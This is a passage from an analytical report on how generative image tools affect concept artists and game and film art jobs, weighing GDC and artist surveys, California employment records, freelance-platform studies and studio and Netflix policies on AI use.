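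These percentages cover only the 40% of respondents who use AI. Of all respondents, about 9%, or some 230 people, made concept images with AI, and about 3% made production art with it. The 230 may not all be concept artists. A producer who generates an image of a harbour for a pitch would count, as would the art leads in the Finnish interviews who made their own first images.

In the January report, 19% of users reported using AI for "asset generation". That category can include placeholders that the studio throws away, while the later 8% covers only production art, so the difference doesn't show that use collapsed. January's list of tools also suggests that few people worked with pictures. ChatGPT was by far the most common tool, at 74% of users, while Midjourney reached 17%, or about 6% of everyone who answered.

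Rates of use also vary by position and type of employer. In January, the rate was 47% among upper managers, 36% among studio directors and 29% among lower-level staff. It was 58% at publishers, marketing agencies and support firms, compared with 30% at game studios. In November, it was 70% at studios that make only mobile games. These figures do not show that managers generate more images than artists, because a manager who drafts emails with ChatGPT gives the same answer as an artist who generates thumbnails.

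### What game artists think of it

Opinion has turned sharply against generative AI since 2024. GDC asks whether the technology is having a positive, negative or mixed effect on the games industry.

| GDC report | Positive | Mixed | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 21% | 57% | 18% |
| 2025 | 13% | 51% | 30% |
| January 2026 | 7% | 30% | 52% |
| November 2026 | 8% | 35% | 55% |

GDC redesigned the survey before January 2026 and warned against comparing the results with earlier years. But the redesign brought in more investors, marketers and other business people, and executives and business staff were the groups most favourable to generative AI. That change alone should have made the answers less negative, so the rise in negative answers from 30% to 52% is probably real, though its exact size is doubtful.

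In January, 64% of people in visual and technical arts thought the effect was negative, the highest share among the large professional groups. The figure was 63% in game design and writing and 59% in programming. With roughly 370 artists in the sample, the margin of error on their figure would be about five points even if GDC had picked them at random, so artists may not differ from programmers. GDC's list of visual arts jobs also runs from concept and environment artists to animators, lighting artists and art directors, and image generators affect their work in very different ways. In November, quality assurance and community support stood out, with 76% seeing a negative effect.

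Survey questions about AI in the industry don't show how respondents use it in their own work, and people who use it aren't always enthusiastic about it. One solo developer in visual arts told GDC that they couldn't compete without some AI but refused to put its output in their game. A senior artist in Ukraine called AI "theft" but used it for fear of being fired.

Respondents who explained their views in January objected mainly to the source of the training data, the energy the systems consume and the threat to jobs. About 30% of more than 1,600 written answers opposed any use of AI. In November, only a tenth of respondents did, and GDC described views as more nuanced. The difference may be partly due to method, because GDC used an AI tool to sort the January answers, and people with strong opinions are more likely to answer an optional question. Respondents in November raised a newer worry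 that people who rely on the tools lose skills or never develop them.

### Pressure to use the tools

At the largest (AAA) studios, 27% of developers felt "encouragement or pressure" to use generative AI, compared with 9% at independent studios. These November figures come from *GDC 調查：四成遊戲開發者已導入生成式 AI*, by the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026). The article misstates the sample size, so its percentages may also be inaccurate.

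The direction of the difference is plausible. In January, 30% of AI users at AAA studios worked with tools their companies had built or licensed, compared with 21% of AI users overall, and a company that has paid for a tool wants people to use it. But "encouragement or pressure" covers experiences as different as a lunchtime demonstration of a new Photoshop feature and a threat to somebody's job.

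In January, 78% of respondents worked at companies with a policy on AI, 15% said theirs had none, and 7% weren't sure. The most common policy, at 28%, let individuals decide whether to use AI. Even then, artists can find it hard to refuse if a lead sets deadlines based on how fast someone works with it.

### Layoffs and the reasons employers give

Of the people who answered in November, 34% had been laid off in the previous two years, according to GamesRadar+'s *34% of game devs were laid off in the past 2 years*. Of those laid off, 54% had not found another job. The layoff rate was 39% in the US and 26% elsewhere. The overall rate in January was 28%, and the larger share of Americans among November's respondents accounts for only about one point of the increase.

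林 (2026) reports in *遊戲開發者大會報告：三分之一從業人員遭裁 AI 應用衝擊勞動市場* that the share of respondents out of work also rose, from 13% to 21% between the two reports. Most of them, about 18% of the whole sample, had lost their jobs in the recent layoffs. Layoffs were much more common at big companies. According to what workers told GDC, 68% of AAA studios had laid people off in the previous year, compared with 35% of established independents and 14% of new ones.

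Those figures include layoffs for any reason. In January, GDC asked people affected by layoffs to choose up to three reasons their employers had given. Restructuring was the most common at 43%, followed by budget cuts and market conditions at 38% each and cancelled projects at 32%. Only 6% chose automation or the introduction of AI.

The 6% measures what employers said, and employers have reasons to be vague. A studio that expects two artists with generators to do the work of three can call the change restructuring, and the artist who leaves may never learn that AI was a factor. Some firms have a reason to blame AI instead, because investors may prefer that explanation to a failed game. When GDC asked what lay behind the layoffs, respondents named AI among the causes, along with mismanagement, greed, unrealistic expectations and tariffs. Workers at a single studio can't easily separate these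 causes either, and employment records offer a better test.

Layoff figures also leave out juniors whom studios never hire. In GDC's survey of 50 students, 74% worried about their job prospects in games and 57% thought AI was having a negative effect on the industry. They mentioned a shortage of entry-level jobs, competition from experienced people who had been laid off, and displacement by AI. One had been applying for internships for three years. With so few students, the 74% could easily be off by 12 points, and their reasons include a hiring slump that would worry them even without AI. Their teachers were more pessimistic, with 87% of 105 educators saying they expected the state of the industry to hurt their students' chances of a job or had already seen it happen.

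### A survey of professional visual artists

Jiang and colleagues surveyed 378 artists between October 2025 and January 2026, and the answers were much more negative than GDC's. All the respondents had earned money from visual art, and three-quarters made their living mainly from it. They included concept artists, illustrators, graphic designers, animators, 3D artists and tattoo artists, and the results don't separate these occupations.

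In this group, 85% never used any generative AI in their work, and 88% never used image generators. Almost everyone (99%) disliked the technology, 92% of them strongly. Some had tried it early and stopped. One illustrator gave up Midjourney and a similar program after learning that their makers had collected art without permission, and another never got a usable result from the tools.

Artists who refused to use image generators still encountered AI-generated images in their work. Among respondents, 45% came across such images in their practice daily and another 25% weekly. A 3D artist who never used the tools had received generated images from clients and had to "springboard off" them, much as Canavan described.

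A third of the artists (33%) said that clients or employers now expected work sooner, while 65% had seen no change. Only 15% ever used generative AI, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 18% of the sample faced shorter deadlines without using it. Their clients may have been thinking of how fast a generator works, or how fast a competitor who uses one can deliver.

The questions about careers produced some of the bleakest answers in any of these surveys:

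| Effect of generative AI, according to the artists | Share |
|---|---|
| Fewer opportunities to earn | 90% |
| Less secure jobs or less stable clientele | 75% |
| Disruption to employment or business | 61% |
| Less individual bargaining power | 57% |
| Lower income | 54% |

Another 43% were neutral about the effect on their income. The gap between 54% and 90% may mean that many artists saw work disappear from the market while their own earnings held up, perhaps because existing clients stayed with them. It could also mean that people judge their industry's prospects more harshly than their own finances. Respondents had to estimate how much of a bad year was due to AI, which is hard because film and games have been cutting jobs for other reasons too. The loss itself was clearer in a few cases, such as that of an art director, concept artist and 3D artist who wrote, "They fired me".

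The artists split almost evenly between those whose clients or bosses had encouraged them to use AI, those who had been discouraged, and those who had experienced neither. Their written comments suggest that much of the split depends on who they worked for. Encouragement came mostly from formal employers, who expected greater efficiency. One artist's former boss had announced that "employees who want a future in this company need to embrace Ai". Freelancers' clients were the main source of discouragement, because they worried about copyright, quality and reputation. This fits GDC's finding that pressure is greater at large studios, and it means that refusing to use AI can help some freelancers attract clients. One illustrator had a "somewhat curated clientele", many of whom came partly because the illustrator didn't use AI. Some of the artists who chose "neither" had actually been encouraged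 by some clients and discouraged by others.

Only 17% felt positive about their career prospects. These respondents tended to believe that people would keep valuing human work or come to value it again, that the disruption from AI would be temporary, or that they could adapt.

### How recruitment shapes the answers

Jiang and colleagues checked that respondents were artists. They found 35 through flyers at a professional convention and through artists they trusted. The lead researcher is also a professional illustrator, and artists in their network recruited the other 343 by sharing a form on social media that asked for a portfolio or other proof of professional work.

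Checking portfolios keeps out impostors but does not reduce selection bias. Artists tend to follow other artists who share their views, so a survey link that starts among opponents of AI will mostly reach more opponents. An illustrator who uses Midjourney every day may have left those circles, or may see the link and expect a hostile reception. The researchers also told people that the survey was about AI's effects on the workplace, which they acknowledge could attract people with strong or negative experiences. Respondents were not paid, so grievance may have been a motive, as with the dozen game concept artists.

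Some simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose that artists who never use AI were r times as likely to end up in the survey as artists who do. If 15% of respondents use it, the share among all artists would be:

true share = 15r / (15r + 85)

| Non-users' likelihood of answering, compared with users' | Share of all artists who use AI |
|---|---|
| The same | 15% |
| Twice as high | 26% |
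| Three times as high | 35% |
| Five times as high | 47% |

A threefold difference would therefore turn 15% into roughly GDC's January figure for game workers. Nobody knows the real value of r, but three is plausible for a survey that spreads from friend to friend.

The same correction has much less effect on a nearly unanimous answer. If artists who dislike AI had been ten times as likely to respond as the rest, the 99% would fall only to 91%. The survey is therefore stronger evidence that most professional artists in these circles dislike AI than it is of how many use it. This kind of correction cannot account for people the survey link never reached, such as staff artists at a mobile games company in Shenzhen. Only 10 of the 372 respondents who gave their location lived in East or South East Asia, and 218 lived in the US.

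GDC's sample is slanted too. In January's survey, 55% of respondents had attended the conference in the previous ten years, which takes money or an employer willing to pay. GDC's three-point margin of error covers only random sampling error, not bias from who gets invited or who replies. The two samples also came from noticeably different communities, with about two-thirds of the artists surveyed by Jiang and colleagues identifying as LGBTQ+, compared with 28% of GDC's respondents.

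It would help to start from a list of names, because researchers could then see who hadn't replied and follow up with them. A union such as the Animation Guild has a list of its members. The Strategic National Arts Alumni Project, a survey of North American arts graduates, uses colleges' alumni records, so it can reach people who have left the arts, whom a survey of working artists misses. Neither list matches the population of concept artists, because many freelancers belong to no union and arts graduates include musicians and dance teachers.

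### Why the rates of use differ so widely

The highest rates of AI use come from people who answer for a whole company. A research firm held 101 confidential interviews with senior studio leaders for a study reported in VGC's *Report finds that 94% of studios use AI* (2026). Although 94% of the studios used AI, more than half the leaders said it wasn't deeply embedded in production.

A studio counts as a user if anybody in it uses AI. If each of a studio's 30 workers independently has a one in ten chance of using it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. So nearly all studios could count as users even if nine workers in ten did not use AI. GDC's January survey found a smaller gap of this kind, with 36% of respondents using AI themselves and 52% saying that somebody at their company or in their department did.

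Companies that sell AI benefit when surveys show that many people use it. *AI in video games* (Santra, 2026) reports another survey, commissioned by Google Cloud, which sells AI services to game studios. It found that 87% of 615 game developers in the US, South Korea, Norway, Finland and Sweden used AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. Adobe, which sells image generators inside Photoshop, also surveys creative workers about AI. Even an honest vendor survey may go to people the vendor can easily reach, many of whom are already its customers.

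| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGC | 101 studio leaders | Any AI in the studio | 94% |
| Santra | 615 game developers | AI agents at work | 87% |
| GamesRadar+ | 2,600 game workers | Any generative AI at work | 40% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 378 visual artists | Any generative AI at work | 15% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 378 visual artists | Image generators at work | 12% |
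| IT之家 | 2,600 game workers | Concept images or visual ideas | about 9% |

GDC's respondents were far more likely than the artists to use some kind of generative AI (40% against 15%), but slightly less likely to use it for images (about 9% against 12%). Most of the overall gap comes from programmers using coding assistants and managers using ChatGPT. Text tools added little to the artists' total because most of those who refused image generators also refused chatbots. The exceptions used text tools for chores such as transcribing meetings or finding keywords for an online shop.

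The 9% is still a rate for all respondents, not for game artists. If visual and technical artists made up 16% of November's sample, as they did in January's, there were about 420 of them. The share of these artists who made concept images with AI could then be anywhere from zero, if all 230 people who did so were designers, producers and marketers, to 55%, if all 230 were artists. A table of image use by profession would show the actual share.

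### Hidden use

Some respondents may also hide their use of AI, even in anonymous surveys. A game designer in California told GDC in an anonymous survey, "I don't tell anyone how I use AI, for fear of backlash." One of the illustrators and concept artists surveyed by Jiang and colleagues wrote that "being caught with AI art is a death sentence" in any serious field, because art directors immediately blacklist the artist. Artists who believe this have a strong motive to say they never use AI.

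A survey's design can strengthen the motive to hide AI use. Jiang and colleagues needed to keep out fraudulent replies, so they sent each verified artist a personal link, after most had submitted a portfolio or similar proof of their work. A respondent who secretly used Midjourney therefore had to trust the researchers with an admission that could end a career. If half the users in the sample hid their use, the true rate would be 30% instead of 15%. Concealment and selection bias both lower the measured rate here, so together they could produce a large underestimate even if each were modest.

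Pressure can also lead employees to overstate their use of AI when the chief executive has told everyone to embrace it. Someone who opened the approved tool twice and went back to drawing may report using it, particularly if they suspect that managers will see the results.

Randomised response is a survey method for awkward questions, such as whether someone uses AI. Each person privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission, but the researcher can still estimate the share of people who use AI. If a share y of everyone says "yes", that estimate is 2y − 1, so 65% saying "yes" would mean that 30% use it. The estimate is less precise than one from a direct question, so the survey needs a larger sample. The method also works only if people trust that the coin toss keeps their real answer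 private.

Using a coin flip to keep survey answers private doesn't reveal AI use by people who don't know they are using it or don't think it counts. An artist may extend the edge of a canvas with one of Photoshop's generative tools and still say they never use generative AI, because they associate the term with typing a prompt into Midjourney. Several of the artists surveyed by Jiang and colleagues were trying to keep such tools out of their work. One hadn't updated Photoshop in a long time and had to keep switching new features off, and another had stopped using Adobe's programs because they feared the company would train its models on clients' work. Asking about particular actions, such as filling in part of a picture or generating a reference, would catch more of this use than asking about "generative AI".

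## Employment, freelance and hiring records

Unlike surveys, payroll and platform records don't depend on who chooses to answer or on what people will admit about using AI. American employers report their staff numbers for unemployment insurance, and freelance platforms log every job clients post. But US job statistics have no category for concept artists, and a record that a job has ended rarely gives the real reason.

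### The Otis College study of California

Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026), a study by Patrick Adler and Taner Osman, reports that California had about 848,000 creative jobs at the peak in late 2022 and about 734,000 in 2025. Employment in film, television and sound fell by 29.6%. Adler and Osman conclude that AI was not responsible for the losses.

Otis College's job counts come from the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, which draws on unemployment insurance records. Like the payroll data behind the CVL forecast, the census leaves out freelancers. It counts every employee in an industry, including accountants as well as animators. Otis College's definition of the creative economy has nine sectors, including fashion, advertising, architecture and "new media", which covers technology companies.

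Adler and Osman reason that if AI were destroying jobs, the occupations most exposed to it would have shrunk the most. They used three exposure scores, including versions of the Eloundou and Felten scores. On all three, the most exposed quarter of creative occupations had grown faster than the rest of California's economy. Writers, software developers and artists gained jobs after ChatGPT's release, while actors and dancers lost them.

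This test is a poor guide to the effect of image generators, because none of its three scores measures exposure to image generators in particular. Felten, Raj and Seamans have published separate scores for image generation, which would have suited the question better. The exposed group also combines artists with software developers, whose numbers could rise enough to hide a fall among concept artists. It is also unclear which workers the comparison covers, since the main text describes jobs in California and the methods section describes national data from a household survey.

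The second test is a shift-share analysis, which divides a change in employment into national, industry and regional parts. Suppose that a state starts with 1,000 film jobs. Over three years, total US employment grows by 3%, film employment across the country falls by 10%, and the state's film employment falls by 20%. (These figures are invented.) The state's loss of 200 jobs then breaks down as follows:

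- **National effect:** 1,000 × 3% = +30
- **Industry effect:** 1,000 × (−10% − 3%) = −130
- **Regional effect:** 1,000 × (−20% + 10%) = −100

Adler and Osman estimate that the regional effect accounts for 57,000 of the jobs lost in California's creative economy, half of the total. They attribute the other half to the industries' troubles nationwide.

Shift-share analysis shows where jobs disappeared, but not why. If image generators eliminated 5% of film jobs in every state, the whole loss would be counted in the industry effect, along with losses from strikes and cancelled series. Adler and Osman examined the regional effect further by checking whether California lagged furthest behind the country in the sectors most exposed to AI. They found no such pattern, but with only nine sectors, a moderate relationship would be hard to detect.

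Some of the regional results also conflict. According to the study, every sector did worse than national and industry trends would predict, but the more exposed sectors matched or beat the national pace. The four sectors listed as having the largest regional losses lost only 17,100 jobs in total. The other five can't account for the remaining 39,900 if each lost fewer than 4,000, the smallest loss on the list. The list may leave out film, which would explain the gap.

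Adler and Osman also interviewed more than 20 people in visual effects, animation, post-production, motion graphics and software. None said AI had replaced an entire role, but one video editor told them, "We don't have a budget for an assistant editor anymore", and had been offered AI tools instead. The assistant's job is gone, though the employer may have cut the budget before considering AI. By contrast, the owner of a visual effects company described a television production where 15 artists were fixing AI output and their wages cancelled out the savings.

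The study makes a good case that AI did not cause most of California's losses. It is much weaker evidence about concept artists, because there are so few of them. To use invented figures again, if California had 3,000 concept artists and half lost their jobs, those 1,500 losses would be a disaster for the profession but only about 1.3% of the 114,000.

### Strikes, fewer commissions and production elsewhere

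The strongest evidence against AI as the main cause is the timing. Otis College (2024) reported that California lost 70,840 creative jobs in 2023, the year of the Hollywood writers' and actors' strikes, and that film, television and sound accounted for 59% of them. A separate annual update, Otis College (2026), reported much smaller falls of 0.9% for 2024 and 2.9% for 2025. Reversing those two falls from the total of 734,000 gives about 763,000 creative jobs in the third quarter of 2023. Around 85,000 of the 114,000 lost jobs had therefore gone by then, when few studios were using image generators for much more than trials.

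The smaller falls afterwards may hide job losses from other causes, including AI, because people returning from the strikes partly offset them. Film and television regained close to 15,000 jobs once the strikes ended, according to Otis College, but the industry still had 25% fewer jobs than in 2022. Total creative employment fell slightly in 2024 despite this recovery, so other jobs must have disappeared.

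Streaming companies had also been ordering more series than they could pay for from subscriptions. The number of streaming series nationally rose from 260 in 2019 to 539 in 2022, then fell to 414 in 2025, according to a Los Angeles County study cited in *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (Hall, 2026). When companies make fewer series, they need fewer production designers, set builders and concept artists, whether or not the artists use AI.

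Los Angeles also lost production to other places. Its share of streaming series fell from 34.6% in 2019 to 23.6% in 2025, when it had about 98 series; at its 2019 share, it would have had about 143. Theatrical film production fell by 52% over the same years, and lost market share accounts for more than three-quarters of that decline, according to the county study. The local film and television industry averaged 92,454 payroll jobs in 2025, 36.3% below its 2022 peak.

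The decline continued into 2026, even though California had expanded its production incentives. Crews spent 4,171 days filming on location in Los Angeles in the third quarter, 4.8% fewer than a year earlier and nearly 29% below the five-year average (Fuster, 2026, *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3*). Shooting days are a better guide to work for carpenters and camera crews than for concept artists, who can work in Los Angeles on a film shot in Budapest.

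Discussions of AI often cite figures like these. For example, Hannan (2026), in *AI & the Film Industry*, describes unions' fears of displacement and then notes that Los Angeles production jobs fell by over 35% between October 2022 and February 2026. That period covers almost the whole history of generative AI in film, but also two strikes and the end of the streaming boom.

Game studios hired heavily during the pandemic, when people played more, and began cutting back when sales growth and investment slowed. The reasons workers gave GDC for layoffs fit this history.

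These causes can also combine with AI. A studio that has just lost a third of its budget has more reason than a well-funded one to try a generator in place of a freelance environment designer. The loss of that job could correctly be attributed to both the budget and the generator, since without the generator the studio would have had to keep paying somebody to do the work.

### Checking the CVL forecast

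CVL Economics surveyed managers at the end of 2023 and, based on the results, forecast that 203,800 US jobs would be affected. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, 62,000 of the jobs in the forecast are in California and are likely to be "disrupted" by 2026.

From late 2022, California lost 114,000 creative jobs, nearly twice the forecast of 62,000. Its film, television and sound employment fell by 29.6%, compared with CVL's national figure of 21.4% for film, television and animation. Most of these losses came before CVL began its survey. From the third quarter of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, the net loss across Otis College's nine sectors was about 29,000 jobs. That figure probably understates the later losses because the period begins in the middle of the actors' strike, but it also includes jobs lost for reasons other than AI and in industries that CVL didn't cover,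 such as fashion.

Adler and Osman's conclusion doesn't refute the forecast either, because CVL Economics included merged jobs in its count, and payroll totals don't show those. California's records don't support the claim many people took from the forecast, that AI would eliminate about a fifth of film jobs within three years. CVL Economics also worked on the Los Angeles County study, which attributed the fall in film production mainly to lost market share.

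### Image work on freelance platforms

The effects of image generators should appear on freelance platforms sooner than in studio payrolls, because a client who wants one picture can try a generator instead of posting a job. Employment contracts change more slowly, as Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* points out, and most employees do a mix of tasks that AI can only partly take over.

Researchers have mostly studied these platforms using difference-in-differences. They measure how much image work changed after the generators appeared, then subtract the change in work that the generators shouldn't have affected. This removes the effect of anything that hit the whole platform, such as a recession. The result is credible only if the two kinds of work would probably have changed in similar ways without AI.

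*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, by Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou, follows about 81,000 freelancers on the platform Upwork from January 2022 to April 2023. The researchers compared people who offered design, image editing and art with people in less affected occupations. After April 2022, when OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, the image freelancers' monthly jobs fell by 2.1% and their monthly earnings by 5.2%, relative to the others. Allowing for the margin of error, the fall in earnings could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 9%.

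Freelancers in the sample earned around $200 a month on Upwork, so the average effect of 5.2% was only about $10 a month. This estimate may be too low for two reasons. Few clients could use DALL-E 2 in its first months, so the "after" period includes months when little had changed. Hui and colleagues could also see only profiles that were still active in April 2023, which leaves out artists who had already stopped using the platform. However, they had only a few months of data from before April 2022 to check that the two groups had been following the same trend.

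A good record didn't protect freelancers, and those with higher past earnings seemed to lose more, though some results were too noisy to confirm this. Hui and colleagues suggest that weaker freelancers may have adopted the tools more readily, or that stronger ones kept charging high prices when clients had a cheap alternative.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, studied clients' job posts rather than freelancers' earnings. They collected nearly 1.4 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large platform that they don't name, sorted them by the skills clients listed, and compared graphic design and 3D modelling with data entry, video services and audio services. In the year after image generators became public in July 2022, posts for image work fell by 17% more than posts for the comparison jobs. The figure was about 18% for graphic design alone and about 16%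 for 3D modelling. The relative drop was already 13% before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so ChatGPT can't explain all of it.

The averages in their paper show where the estimate comes from. The percentages below are approximate conversions from logarithms and describe weekly posts in a typical country.

| Kind of job | Change after July 2022 |
|---|---|
| Graphic design | −30% |
| 3D modelling | −27% |
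| Data entry | −22% |
| Video services | −13% |
| Audio services | −7% |

All five kinds of work declined. Graphic design fell by 30%, while the three comparison jobs fell by about 14% on average, so graphic design ended up at 81% (0.70/0.86) of where it would have been if it had followed them. The result depends on the comparison used, since graphic design did only about 10% worse than data entry but 25% worse than audio services.

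In the same table, graphic design rose from 22.2% to 24.3% of posts, and the three comparison jobs together rose from 12.2% to 13.5%. Graphic design's share of total posts therefore grew only slightly more slowly than theirs. The main estimate probably differs because it gives each country equal weight, so a fall in a small market counts as much as one in a large market. The 17% is better evidence of a widespread shift across countries than of the total number of image jobs lost.

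The result on 3D modelling is more relevant to concept art than the one on graphic design, but it is less certain. Demirci and colleagues repeated their analysis with three other statistical methods. For 3D modelling, two gave declines similar to the original estimate, but the third gave a decline of about 3%, too small to distinguish from zero. For graphic design, all four methods gave declines of between 12% and 18%. The published version, *Who is AI replacing?* (2025), kept the headline figure of 17%.

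Data entry and audio work also depend less on the games industry than 3D modelling does. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* lists the crisis in games as another possible reason for the fall in image work. Difference-in-differences can't remove the effect of a slump that hits only one of the groups it compares.

Not every study of these markets found a decline. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (2023) compared markets for image-related work with others after the first public image generator appeared. It concluded that the generators of the time might not be powerful or general enough to affect a wide range of jobs. The tools have improved so much since then that both this result and the declines in the other two studies are best read as describing the periods studied, not the present.

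*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by OpenAI and Upwork, provides more recent figures. OpenAI sells an image generator and Upwork earns money when clients hire people, so both have an interest in showing that image generators and hired workers can coexist. The report gives each kind of work as a share of all job posts on Upwork.

| Kind of work | Share, first half of 2026 | Change on a year earlier (percentage points) |
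|---|---|---|
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.47% | −0.14 |
| Video and animation | 9.98% | +1.38 |
| 3D modelling and computer-aided design | 1.34% | +0.04 |
| Art and illustration | 1.10% | −0.14 |

Graphic design and art and illustration each lost 0.14 points of their share of Upwork posts. That was just over 1% of graphic design's share, but about 11% of the share of art and illustration, a much smaller category. Video grew strongly, even though programs that generate video were improving fast. This fits the idea that clients keep hiring people to deliver a finished sequence but increasingly make single pictures themselves. Art and illustration accounted for 5.9% of the ChatGPT conversations that Chin and colleagues sampled, more than five times its share of Upwork posts, though many of those conversations must have come from people who would never have hired an artist.

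These are shares of all Upwork posts, which fell in number between early 2023 and early 2025, so a category could keep its share and still lose work. Chin and colleagues had no comparison group to isolate the effect of AI, and they call their results descriptive.

### How far platform jobs resemble studio concept art

An Upwork job might be a logo, a book cover or a portrait of a game character. The freelancer sends the picture, the client pays, and they may never work together again. A generator that makes an acceptable portrait has therefore done the whole job.

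A concept artist at a studio might spend six weeks on one harbour town, attending reviews, answering the 3D team's questions and changing the walkways when the level designer moves the lighthouse. A generator can replace some of the pictures without replacing the artist, who knows the reasons for the town's layout. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on employment, warns that studies of freelance platforms largely leave out what happens inside teams and firms, so their results are hard to extend to the rest of the labour market.

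Some concept art does resemble platform work. A small developer may commission three mood paintings to show a publisher, and an independent film-maker may want a few pictures for a pitch. Clients can easily replace these jobs because nobody has to build anything from the pictures. A freelancer on a film falls between the two cases, working as part of the team but on a contract that the studio can decline to renew.

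I would be wrong to treat a 17% fall in posts as a forecast for art departments.

The figure covers jobs that were unusually easy to replace, which biases it upward as an estimate for studio work. But it also reflects generators much weaker than today's, and that biases it downward.

### Junior hiring and outsourcing

*Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) summarises earlier research in which employment of younger workers in AI-exposed occupations fell sharply relative to that of older workers, while experienced workers' employment stayed broadly stable. The research doesn't single out artists, but the pattern would fit the loss of entry-level posts that CVL Economics expected.

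Adler and Osman write that entry-level creative roles may shrink but that this isn't yet happening at scale. Their payroll data can't confirm this, because the census doesn't record workers' age or experience. According to Otis College's annual update, the number of creative professionals in California grew by 2.1% in 2025, even as total creative employment fell. The growth figure is an estimate from a statistical model that combines past trends with national survey data, and it doesn't separate juniors from seniors.

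Established freelancers on Upwork did no better than others, which seems to suggest that experience doesn't protect artists. But freelancers and studio artists compete differently. A beginner on a platform can use a generator to offer clients something close to an expert's picture at a lower price. A junior at a studio doesn't sell pictures to clients, and may be competing with a lead who has the same generator and ten more years of experience.

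Losses in outsourced work are even harder to trace. If a Californian studio stops sending environment designs to a firm in another country, the lost jobs are abroad and don't show up in California's payroll records. Freelancers in countries that receive outsourced work do report losses. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) describes interviews with 30 platform freelancers in Bangladesh, 11 of them in design and media. Ten of those 11 used generative AI, and seven said it was replacing work. Mostafizur Rahman, a graphic designer and video editor, said that a logo that used to take three to five days now took AI 15 minutes at most. These freelancers make logos and web graphics more often than game environments, but their accounts show that someone can depend on a tool while losing commissions to it.

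### Pay and job advertisements

Average pay in California's creative economy rose by 23% in the year to the third quarter of 2025, to about $240,000, according to Otis College's annual update. Technology companies drove most of the increase, so the average is almost useless for judging concept artists' pay. Official statistics don't include their day rates, and a studio can cut an artist's income without changing the rate by hiring them for fewer days.

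Upwork's records suggest that skill with AI brings more work rather than better hourly pay. Chin and colleagues compared AI-related job posts with others in the same category and month. Fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for the AI-related jobs, but hourly rates were only about 1.5% higher. Freelancers hired by the hour for AI-related jobs worked about 41% more hours in their first 90 days. These averages cover everything from chatbots to video, so an illustrator who learns to use an image generator may not see the same gains.

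Staff artists can lose out in a similar way if they produce more for the same salary. Adler and Osman's interviewees said that when AI saved time, employers set tighter deadlines and asked for more work. One 3D animator called the result "an arms race".

Two job advertisements from late 2026, Beffio's for a lead concept artist and Keywords Studios' for a senior environment concept artist, both ask for experienced people who can make a design usable in production. Two advertisements are too few to show much about which skills studios now want. If half of all concept art advertisements were for senior posts, two chosen at random would both be senior a quarter of the time. To find out whether junior posts are disappearing, researchers would need to count advertisements by seniority at the same studios every year since 2021 and check how many of those posts the studios filled.

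## Company policies, union contracts and legal rules

Concept artists often have little say in whether they use image generators. An employer's policy, a client's conditions or a union contract may decide this for them, and copyright law affects what employers want. These documents show who has authority over the tools, but not how closely people follow the rules. Many rules cover only employees or only finished images, so they leave out much freelance and preliminary work.

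### Studios that forbid, permit and promote image generators

Games Workshop, the British company behind the *Warhammer* miniatures, has one of the stricter policies. In its half-year report of January 2026, chief executive Kevin Rountree wrote that the company did not allow AI-generated content or the use of AI in its design processes. The ban applies from the first sketch, as does Larian's ban on using AI for concept art, adopted the same month. Rountree also noted that phones and laptops now come with AI features whether the company wants them or not, which suggests that a complete ban is hard to enforce.

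Wizards of the Coast, which publishes the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, buys much of its art from freelancers. Since December 2023 it has barred contributing artists from using generative AI to create final *Magic* products. A month later the company defended a promotional image as human work, then admitted that the picture, which came from an outside supplier, contained AI-generated parts. It blamed features that had been added to standard programs such as Photoshop. The company's rule therefore depends on freelancers and suppliers knowing when their software uses generative AI.

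Electronic Arts (EA) promotes generative AI tools. In October 2025 it announced a partnership with Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, to develop models and tools for its artists. They planned software to preview whole 3D environments from prompts, which overlaps with an environment designer's early work. EA presented the partnership as a way for artists to work faster.

Krafton, the South Korean publisher of *PUBG*, declared itself an "AI first" company in the same month. Its chief financial officer then told investors that it had frozen hiring except in AI and original game development, and that each employee's productivity had to rise. He openly linked AI to hiring, but the freeze exempts original game teams, which need a lot of concept art.

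Under Games Workshop's rule, the designer of the harbour town would have to research and sketch the port without AI. Wizards' wording would arguably let her generate 20 ports as references and then paint one by hand. If her studio left the choice to individuals, which was the most common policy in GDC's January survey, she could work either way.

### Netflix's guidance to production partners

Netflix allows the companies that make its programmes to use image generators, under conditions that depend on how the images will be used. Its guidance, published in August 2025, also covers "partner vendors", which could include subcontractors, according to TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production*. An outsourced concept artist may therefore have to follow the guidance without dealing with Netflix.

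Partners are supposed to check five conditions, which Willison (2025) reproduces. In short:

- The output doesn't copy recognisable features of copyrighted material or material the production doesn't own.
- The tool doesn't store, reuse or train on the production's data.
- Where possible, people use the tool in a secure company environment.
- The generated material is temporary and won't be part of what the partner delivers.
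- Nobody uses AI to replace performances or union-covered work, or to generate new ones, without consent.

A partner who answers "no" or "unsure" to any of these has to consult Netflix. Broadcast reports that Netflix accepts mood boards and reference images as long as it knows about them. According to Cineuropa, producers need written approval for anything beyond such low-risk uses.

Netflix's controls on generative AI are lightest in early ideation, where concept artists do much of their work. Producers must ask permission to use a generated building in the finished programme, but they only have to tell Netflix about generated images on a mood board. The consent condition for union-covered work might protect an artist who would otherwise have drawn those images. But it doesn't specify whose consent the producer needs, and it doesn't protect artists at firms with no union contract.

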